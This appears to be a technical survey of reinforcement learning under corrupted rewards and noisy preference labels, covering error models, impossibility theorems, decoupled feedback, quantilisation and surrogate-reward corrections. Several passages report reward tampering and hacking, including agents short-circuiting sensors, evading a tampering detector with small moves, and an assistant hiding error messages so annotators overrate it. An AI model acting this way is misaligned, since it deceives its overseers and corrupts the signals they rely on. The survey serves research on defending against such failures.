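# Robustness to corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning and to label noise in preference learning

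## Reward signals, preference labels and the ways each can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical signal called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Game-playing programs and robots learn this way, as do large language models in the later stages of their training.

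The reward in reinforcement learning can be wrong. Sensors fail, software has bugs, human judges misread or click the wrong button, and people sometimes tamper with the data. The agent learns from the observed reward as if it were correct, even when it differs from the true reward, which is what the designer wants maximised. One body of research studies wrong rewards directly. Another studies wrong labels in human comparisons, which developers use to train a model that supplies the reward. The two define error differently and prove different results about it.

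### States, policies and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent chooses an action, and that action and the environment's current state determine the probability of each possible next state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, where the state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in each state. Its value is its expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent has no changing state to track and only chooses among options ("arms") of unknown quality.

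Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learner. When rewards can be wrong, the definition must specify whether to count the true reward or the observed one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the true reward, so an agent with a perfect score on a broken sensor can still have very high regret. Regret suits online learning, where the agent gathers its own data as it learns. An offline learner gets a fixed dataset, and theorists instead bound its suboptimality gap, which is the value of some target policy minus the value of the policy the learner returns.

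### From comparisons to a policy

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by asking people to compare. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and that mark is the preference label. Most methods assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a reward r and

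P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Annotators are equally likely to choose either response when the rewards are equal, and they choose the better one about 95% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Under this model, some labels will contradict the true ranking, most often when the rewards are close. Research on label noise deals with additional errors, such as a label that somebody reversed after the annotator gave it.

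The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labelled pairs. If the model already scores the better response 3 points higher, a correct label on that pair has a weight of about 0.05 in the update, while a reversed label has a weight of about 0.95. One reversed label therefore cancels about 20 correct ones on such a pair.

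Developers then train the language model itself, now in the role of the policy, to produce responses with high scores. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so the problem is close to a bandit. The training objective is

expected score − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Lambert shows that the best policy for this objective multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The exponential makes the policy sensitive to scoring errors. With β = 0.1, scoring a response 0.5 too high multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by e^5, about 148.

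Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that trains the policy directly on labelled pairs. The trained policy still contains an implicit reward function, which wrong labels distort through the same logistic curve.

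### Rewards from a checker

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this program, called a verifier, compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

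If two responses in a group of eight are correct, each gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted responses get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

### A scale of error models

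Researchers have formalised "wrong" in at least six ways. The table puts them roughly in order of severity.

| Error model | What sets the error | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | One constant rate, ε | Rewards and labels |
| Class-dependent flips | One rate for good outputs, another for bad ones | Binary rewards, and labels in ordinary classification |
| Item-dependent flips | A rate that varies with the prompt, response or pair | Rewards and labels |
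| Corrupted share α | An adversary who may alter that fraction of a dataset | Rewards and labels, offline |
| Corruption budget C | An adversary who spends it over a run | Rewards and labels, online |
| Corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) | A fixed function of the state | Rewards |

Experimenters usually inject random flips because a constant rate is easy to control. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls these flips symmetric noise. Some methods, such as conservative DPO (one of the variants in Lambert's book), assume that a set percentage of the preference labels is wrong.

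Verifiers rarely err equally in both directions, and here the class-dependent model fits better. The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often a bad output earns a reward, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is how often a good output is refused one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, write the average observed reward as

FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

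Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (FPR), which for a binary reward equals the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves the correctness signal scaled by J. On one set of mathematics problems, the survey reports a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives (J ≈ 0.90), and a language model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives (J ≈ 0.50). When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, it favours incorrect answers on average. For preference labels, the class is only which of two responses is better. An annotator who favours the left-hand response will make more errors when the right-hand one is better, but shuffling the positions makes the two error rates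 equal.

With item-dependent noise, the error rate can vary from item to item. For example, annotators may err more on long technical answers. Theorists usually still assume some limit on the noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for every item, so that the observed label is informative on each item, not just on average. Many real verifiers break this condition. A checker that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword has a false-positive rate of 1 on those answers, however accurate it is on others.

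In the next two models, an adversary rather than chance corrupts the data. The older is Huber's contamination model from statistics, in which a fraction α of the data comes from a distribution the adversary chooses. This adversary cannot see the clean data and can only add points. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define strong contamination, in which the adversary inspects the full sample and replaces up to a fraction α of it with arbitrary points. The power to delete good data may matter more than the ability to see the sample. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that adversaries who see the sample are formally equivalent to those who do not, provided that both can make the same kinds of change. The result covers Huber's model, among others.

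Papers do not always name these contamination models accurately. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, say they use Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the preference data and rewrites any αN of the N records, both trajectories and labels. That is strong contamination, so their guarantees cover more kinds of corruption than the name suggests. Under either model, some error generally remains even with unlimited data.

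Measuring corruption as a share of a dataset makes little sense when the data arrive round by round in response to the learner's choices. For that setting, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, instead limit the total corruption over the whole run to C. In each round an adversary sees the rewards of all the arms and may change them, and the corruption in that round is the largest change to any arm. Their leading example is click fraud, in which bots call up a competitor's advertisement and never click on it, so that the platform's algorithm stops showing it. A standard algorithm that discards weak arms early can permanently lose the best arm if the adversary corrupts a few opening rounds. Unlike Everitt and colleagues, Lykouris and colleagues measure regret in the altered rewards, though the two measures differ by at most 2C.

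*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) applies the corruption budget to preference labels. The learner picks two options, and the adversary sees the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. The adversary may flip at most C labels in the run. Every flip has size 1, so counting the corrupted rounds gives the same total as adding up the changes. With numerical rewards, the two totals can differ. For example, shifting the reward by 0.01 in each of a hundred rounds corrupts a hundred rounds, but the changes add up to 1.

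In the corrupt reward MDP of Everitt and colleagues, a fixed function, which can differ between states, turns the true reward into the observed one, with no limit on the size of the change. In one hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In a real example, an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward are always close, but rejected this assumption because all their examples violate it. Without some other assumption, an agent cannot learn the true reward.

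The order is rough: a fixed function that errs only in a state the agent never visits does less harm than random flips at a 40% rate. Fixed errors come last because repeated observation does not correct them.

### Fresh noise and persistent error

A cleaning robot moves among ten rooms and gets a reward of 1 when its sensor reads "clean" and 0 otherwise. The sensor is wrong one time in ten, at random, in every room. The reward therefore averages 0.1 in a dirty room and 0.9 in a clean one, and the robot can tell them apart after a few dozen readings. This kind of error is fresh noise, meaning that the error in each reading is independent of the others, so averaging removes it.

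The second sensor is right in nine rooms but always reports the laundry as clean when it is dirty. If the robot visits all ten rooms equally often, this sensor is also wrong on one reading in ten, so an audit of the overall error rate would not distinguish it from the first. Taking more readings in the laundry does not help, because they are all wrong in the same way. A robot that maximises observed reward has an incentive to stay there, and if it does, the sensor's error rate rises from 10% to 100%. This error is persistent, and it is also exploitable because it raises the observed reward and the policy can learn to trigger it. If the laundry were clean and the sensor read "dirty", the robot would learn to avoid it and lose only the reward from that room.

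Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, make nearly the same distinction for verifiers, between random noise and systematic error. They define random noise as independent of the question and the answer, given whether the answer is correct. Its rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic error is a function of the question and the answer, so its rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that with a fixed verifier, the data available during training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers it accepts. Detecting them requires outside information, such as an audit of correctness.

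### Why a guarantee about rewards may fail for labels

Preference labels complicate this picture because random labelling errors can become systematic reward errors. The dataset records each annotator's mistake once, and the reward model is then fitted to it. Random mistakes partly cancel over many similar pairs. The rest affect the reward model's weights, so it gives the same response the same wrong score every time. The policy is therefore trained on a reward whose error is a fixed function of the state, which is the most severe corruption model in the table, even though the label errors were of the mildest kind. Training also pushes the policy toward high scores, so it tends to leave the region that the labelled pairs covered and move to where the reward model is least reliable.

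Random flips also affect binary rewards and preference labels differently. Flipping a binary reward at random shrinks all expected rewards by the same factor J and shifts them by a constant, so the best policy remains the best if J is positive. Flipping preference labels at random changes the preference probabilities, and the logistic curve turns this change into an uneven distortion of the rewards. Suppose that annotators compare each response with the same plain answer, whose reward is 0, and that 10% of the labels are flipped at random. A learner who ignores the flips will, even with unlimited data, infer a reward of 1.83 for a response whose true reward is 3 and 0.99 for one whose true reward is 1.3. A policy that gives the first response half the time and the plain answer otherwise then has a higher true expected reward than a policy that always gives the second response (1.5 against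 1.3), but a lower inferred one (0.92 against 0.99).

A theorem that holds under a given amount of error in the rewards therefore does not necessarily hold under the same amount of error in the labels. It is an open question which guarantees still hold when a model trained on the labels produces the rewards, and under what assumptions about the data and the policy.

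## When corrupted rewards make learning impossible, and what extra feedback repairs

When an agent cannot learn the true reward by taking more readings from a broken sensor, it needs additional assumptions or other sources of feedback. Everitt and colleagues proved theorems about which of these make learning possible.

Their corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) has finitely many states and true rewards between 0 and 1. Its corruption function, C_s(r), gives the observed reward in state s when the true reward is r. A working sensor has C_s(r) = r, while the short-circuited sensor in the shower has C_s(r) = 1 for every r. The agent always observes its state correctly. It is given the class of possible worlds, but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, which is the largest gap, across all worlds in the class, between the true reward the policy earns and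 what the best policy for that world would earn.

### Two worlds with the same observations

If the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, no policy does well. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Where the original has true reward R(s), the mirror has 1 − R(s), and its corruption function turns the reward upside down again before applying the original corruption. The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore

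C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is what the agent observes in the original. With identical observations, the agent behaves identically in both.

Suppose that the agent collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. The two true rewards of each state add up to 1, so it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror is then t − m, and the agent's regrets are

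- original world: M − G
- mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where this gap is widest gives the no-free-lunch theorem: every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible regret.

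In an environment with two states, each worth 0 or 1, an agent that picks a state by coin toss and stays there has an expected regret of at most half the maximum, and learning from possibly corrupt rewards cannot improve on that guarantee. The robot in the shower has the same problem. It could distrust the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading might be the corrupt one.

### A few corrupt states are enough

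The theorem allows any corruption, so Everitt and colleagues tried a much milder setting. The designers guarantee that certain states are safe, and at most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. The environment is also easy, because the agent can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least three quarters have 1/4 or more, and so on.

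One of the two agents studied in this setting maximises observed reward. The other is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each possible world, treats the observed rewards as evidence, and maximises expected true reward. When q is at least 2, both agents can still have a time-averaged regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

An example with four rooms shows why. Their sensors read 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and up to two sensors may be wrong. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the fourth room. But the readings would be the same if the fourth room were really worth 0.25 and the first were worth 1, in which case the agent would lose 0.75 (1 − 1/4) at every step. With a hundred rooms, it could lose 0.99. The Bayesian agent may settle in a different room, depending on its initial beliefs, but it learns nothing more once it has visited every room. Whichever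 room it chooses, there is a world with the same readings in which that room is the worst and another is worth 1.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a general guarantee, but a Bayesian agent whose initial beliefs are accurate still does as well on average as the evidence permits. An agent that treats reward as evidence about a hidden goal, instead of as the goal itself, has less reason to seek out a broken sensor. But a broken sensor can still mislead it, so it is not immune to corruption, as some researchers had hoped it would be.

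A different assumption makes learning possible without extra feedback. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers worlds in which the true reward varies smoothly while corruption produces sharp spikes. If the corruption is spiky enough, an algorithm can detect the corrupt states, and common reinforcement learning methods can then find the best policy. A wide region of inflated rewards with gentle edges would not stand out this way.

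### Feedback about a state from somewhere else

In all of these results, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower inflates the sensor's readings, every reading the agent gets about the shower is inflated. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when an agent in one state can receive a reading about another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is a good idea. The crucial assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the reading, not on which state the reading is about.

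Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt.

| Feedback | Readings while in state 1 | Readings while in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

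The agent knows that at most one state gives wrong readings. With ordinary feedback, it can exclude only (1, 0), which would make both readings wrong, so it cannot tell whether state 2 is really better. With decoupled feedback, it can conclude that the answer is (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states give wrong readings.

By the general theorem, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote, which gives the true reward because at most q of the readings are wrong. If two states may be corrupt, five observing states are enough, however large the errors are. The average regret of the Bayesian agent, which failed before, now shrinks to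 zero. The proof uses a random walk to gather the readings, and its time bound grows exponentially with the distance between states, so it shows that learning is possible but not that it is fast.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if no state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues thought that careful human evaluations, given while the agent is back in the laboratory, could meet it, and that stories could too, because they can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. They were less optimistic about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a person act, because a person's actions mostly concern nearby states. If the agent always misreads what the person does in one state as a wish to stay there, and no other state provides evidence about that state, the agent will stay there.

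The CRMDP leaves out agents that change the reward process by their own actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models this case by letting the agent alter the inputs to its reward function. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, then built a training method for such agents. At each step the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating to update the policy on the rated action. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering shifts the rating by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. A tampering action may then raise the next rating, but that rating applies to an action drawn independently of the tampering action, so the shift contributes nothing to the expected update.

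The experiments used a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and the feedback is stored as the distance between two movable blocks. A standard agent tampered with the feedback by moving the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered in 6% of episodes and earned 13.7. An agent trained directly on the true reward earned 14.8 and also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Using ratings without decoupling reduced tampering to 18%, so decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement. Penalising the standard agent with a trained tampering detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so the results concern accurate feedback that the agent can alter after it is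 given.

The learner also has to use the extra feedback properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested language models on a version of the mirror-world problem. One of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports may reverse, either because the winning button changed or because the scorekeeper started reporting the opposite of every result. The log is the same in both cases. Nik Khah then added one independently verified result, which shows which change occurred, as a reading from a safe state would.

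Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also labelled honest ones as liars 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. The 38% figure is more reliable, because in the swapped case the model made some mistakes even when the prompt stated the answer. Llama-3.1-70B mislabelled honest scorekeepers 26% and 48% of the time in the same two cases. Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. A current model that reasons first may do much better. On the histories where Qwen models had correctly identified the liar, they still followed its report about a new pair of buttons more than 80% of the time when Nik Khah asked in a separate prompt which button paid.

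### Quantilisation

When no extra feedback is available, the agent can protect itself by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a method for this called quantilisation, which the institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser picks at random from the options near the top instead of taking the one with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the draw is very likely safe.

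In the version of Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them uniformly at random and stays there. In an easy environment with |S| states, at least (1 − δ)|S| of them qualify. At most q of these are corrupt, and in the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

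A low threshold admits mediocre states, and a high one leaves so few that the corrupt states make up a large part of the list. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, while the regret of an agent that maximises observed reward can be close to 1. If one state in four is corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75.

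Randomising helps because an optimiser selects states with high observed rewards, and corrupt states often have the highest. It would gain nothing if corrupt states were scattered by chance. The method of randomising also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will usually land in the corrupt state when it does so. A quantiliser that draws from states instead of actions gives each state an equal chance.

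Everitt and colleagues compared quantilisers with two other algorithms on a grid with 25 states. The first was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The second was softmax Q-learning, which is more likely to choose actions with higher learned values. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

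| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time. The quantilisers did far better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because each run ended up on either a good tile or the corrupt one. The formula gives a recommended δ of 0.8 for this grid, but with a single goal tile that setting did worst of the three. Its reward was 0.05, whereas an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given 0.45. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid because it requires high rewards to be common, and most tiles here give only 0.1.

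That dependence is the main weakness of the method. Someone has to know the rough ratio of corrupt options to good ones, and *Embedded Agency* lists how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable risk as open questions. Everitt and colleagues have a general version for environments where the agent can't stay in a good state, but its bound is often weak and they call the algorithm unsuitable for practical use. They were more hopeful about the boat race, where circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could give up that 20% and choose among many winning strategies.

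Taylor's own formulation starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the behaviour of a trusted policy, and samples from its top-scoring fraction. The essay *when to use quantilization* describes Taylor's result that, in this version, quantilising gets the highest expected score possible without making any action more than t times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a policy near its starting distribution, but it penalises an average log-ratio and doesn't cap how much more likely any one response can become.

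### Annotators as observers

Preference labels look like decoupled feedback. Annotators read the responses on their own screens, where a bad response can't tamper with a sensor. Each annotator corresponds to a state from which the agent observes, and each pair of responses corresponds to a state it asks about. If at most q annotators are unreliable and more than 2q annotators label every pair, the majority label is correct. Three annotators per pair would be enough if one were unreliable.

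This works only if errors depend on the annotator and not on the pair being labeled, as with an annotator who reverses every label. The theorem also requires all the other annotators to be right every time. Real annotators all make mistakes, so if q counts everyone who ever errs, it includes all of them and the theorem provides no guarantee. Majority voting can still help, because independent errors tend to cancel. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, their majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs, but if they all mislabel the same pairs, it is wrong on 20%.

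Even when annotators vote independently, taking the majority vote can distort the size of the reward difference, which the Bradley-Terry model ties to the proportion of votes. Suppose that 70% of annotators would choose response A. A majority of three chooses it 78% of the time, so a reward model trained on the majority labels will still rank A higher but will estimate a reward gap about 1.5 times the true one.

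Comparisons remove errors that are the same for every answer. A lenient annotator who rates everything a point too high still gives the right comparison, because the extra point cancels. Uesato and colleagues make the equivalent assumption about tampering. If an annotator favours long answers, the error may not cancel, because it depends on the answer. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) formally requires, for a statistical method that relies on human annotations, that the errors not depend on the true label or the content of the text. Everitt and colleagues considered their assumption natural for faulty sensors, but wrote that misjudgements by human evaluators probably need a different analysis.

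Errors that depend on the content can affect every judge at once. The clearest numbers come from AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of annotators. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine members of a panel were wrong on 51 items, and at least half of the human annotators had chosen the correct label for 29 of them. *JABER* (2026) attributes such overlap partly to shared model families, training data and prompts. People have different habits, but a group of annotators can also share a bias. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowdworkers and experts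 who judged the same pairs disagreed substantially. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would not correct a bias they share.

Sometimes annotators share an error because they all see the same incomplete evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one with a visible error is worth 0, and a failed one with a hidden error is worth −1. If annotators think a clean log means success nine times out of ten, they value it at 0.8, and training will favour hiding the error. A majority vote doesn't correct this mistake, because every annotator who reads the log makes it.

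Lang and colleagues proved that unlimited data does not solve this. When annotators see everything, infinitely many Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the total reward of every sequence of events up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. When they see only part, and what they see is a fixed function of what happened, standard RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to them. If that policy is worse than the best one, it must lead annotators to overrate its results more often than the best policy would, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or do both. As in the shower example, the response controls the evidence about itself, so the feedback is no longer decoupled in the sense that the theorem needs. A policy might also influence the annotators directly, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) counts as a form of reward tampering.

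The mirror-world argument also applies to comparisons. Annotators who tend to choose the better response under a reward r produce the same labels as annotators who tend to choose the worse one under −r. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved more generally that any human behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person turns rewards into choices. Favouring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that annotators lean towards the better response, which the labels alone can't confirm.

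Lang and colleagues show that developers who know what annotators believe after each observation can correct for those beliefs, and in some cases recover the true reward completely. In other cases, enough ambiguity remains to allow arbitrarily high regret. A more direct remedy is to let an annotator read the hidden error messages. Such an annotator is the equivalent of a safe state, and one is enough if that annotator judges every pair and the developers know who it is.

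## Correcting for random errors of known rate

When the rate of each kind of random error is known, a learner can correct for the errors without extra feedback by adjusting the numbers it trains on so that the errors cancel on average. Researchers developed this correction first for classification labels, then for rewards, and then for human preferences. The algebra is almost the same in all three cases, but preference labels need the correction more often than binary rewards do.

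### Making the errors cancel

Suppose that a checker should return 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, with a false-negative rate of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The learner replaces each observed 1 with a number a and each observed 0 with a number b, chosen so that the averages come out right:

- good output: 0.7a + 0.3b = 1
- bad output: 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6(a − b) = 1, where 0.6 is Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR. The solution is a = 1.5 and b = −1/6. A good output now earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1/6 = 0. The general formula is

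corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

Each corrected reward is either 1.5 or −1/6, so no single one is accurate, but their averages are right. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) calls the corrected number a surrogate reward.

They adapted it from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which corrects the training loss of a classifier in the same way. When the learner sees a positive label, it uses the loss

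[(1 − FPR) × loss for "positive" − FNR × loss for "negative"] / J,

and it swaps the roles when it sees a negative one. With the error rates above, a positive label counts 1.5 times the loss for "positive" minus half the loss for "negative". Averaged over the random errors, this equals the loss on the correct label. Natarajan and colleagues proved that a classifier trained this way approaches the best one available as the data grow, although the bound on the error due to limited data rises roughly in proportion to 1/J. The logistic loss, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, stays convex after the correction, so a simple model remains easy to train.

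Classification often needs less correction than this, because a classifier only has to decide whether the probability of "positive" is above or below 50%. Flips at equal rates move every probability towards 50% but never across it, so the best classifier stays the same. With the unequal rates above, an uncorrected classifier would label an item positive only if its true probability exceeded 67%. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two kinds of mistake differently corrects this threshold. Training a reward model is harder, because the model must also get the size of the preference right.

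### More than two reward levels

When the reward can take several values, Wang and colleagues describe the errors with a confusion matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the learner observes reward j when the true reward is i. If R lists the possible true rewards, the surrogate rewards R̂ must satisfy C R̂ = R, which gives

R̂ = C⁻¹ R.

With two reward levels, the determinant of C is J. With more than two, random errors can change which policy looks best even if most readings are correct. For example, a sensor might report rewards of 0 and 1 correctly but read a 10 as a 0 in 95% of cases. The outcome worth 10 then has an average observed reward of 0.5, so an uncorrected learner prefers the outcome worth 1. The correction leaves observed 0s and 1s alone and counts every observed 10 as 200, which brings the average back to 10. The method fails if C has no inverse,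 which happens, for example, when two true rewards produce the same mix of readings.

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the true value of every action, given the usual conditions on the step sizes. Q-learning still converges with noisy updates if they are correct on average and have bounded variance, and the surrogate rewards meet both requirements.

However, the correction slows learning. For a version of Q-learning that can sample any action in any state, the bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². With a binary reward this is 1/J², or about 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 100 at J = 0.1. Learning slows because the correction increases the variance of the rewards. If both error rates are 45%, an observed 1 counts as 5.5 and an observed 0 as −4.5, so the learner has to detect a difference of 1 between true rewards from corrected rewards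 that are 10 apart. At J = 0 the correction formula divides by zero. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the raw and surrogate rewards, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

### When a binary reward needs no correction

Random errors at constant rates only scale and shift the average binary reward. If J is positive and all episodes have the same length, a learner with enough data can therefore find the best policy without knowing the error rates.

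This stops being true when the agent can end an episode early. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. When they changed 70% of them, J was still positive at 0.3, because there were no true rewards of −1 to change. But the average observed reward was −0.4 per step, so an agent could reduce its total observed penalty by letting the pole fall early.

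The scores suggest that agents learned to do this. Two deep Q-learning agents scored 17 and 12 out of 200 with the uncorrected rewards, and 186 and 195 with surrogate rewards. When 30% of the rewards were wrong, the average reward was still positive, at 0.4. The second agent then scored 169 without correction and 199 with it.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on five Atari games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Surrogate rewards based on the true error rates raised the total score by 70% at a noise level of 10% and by 120% at 30%. These gains are large for errors that should leave J positive, probably in part because points are rare in these games. If an agent scores on one step in a hundred and 10% of all readings are flipped, more than nine tenths of the points it observes are false, and it collects them just by staying alive. The gains were uneven, and in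 one game the correction slightly lowered the score at 10% noise. Most of these results average only three training runs.

Agents trained on surrogate rewards sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the added noise made the agents explore more.

### Continuous rewards

A robot's reward is often a continuous quantity, such as its speed. Wang and colleagues divided the range of such rewards into intervals and treated each interval as one reward level. Their correction also uses only the observed reward, although similar situations usually have similar rewards.

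In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) model reward errors with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. The reward shifts by a whole number of interval widths. They train a network, the critic, to predict the distribution of observed intervals from the state, the action and the next state. The learner takes the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward back into it.

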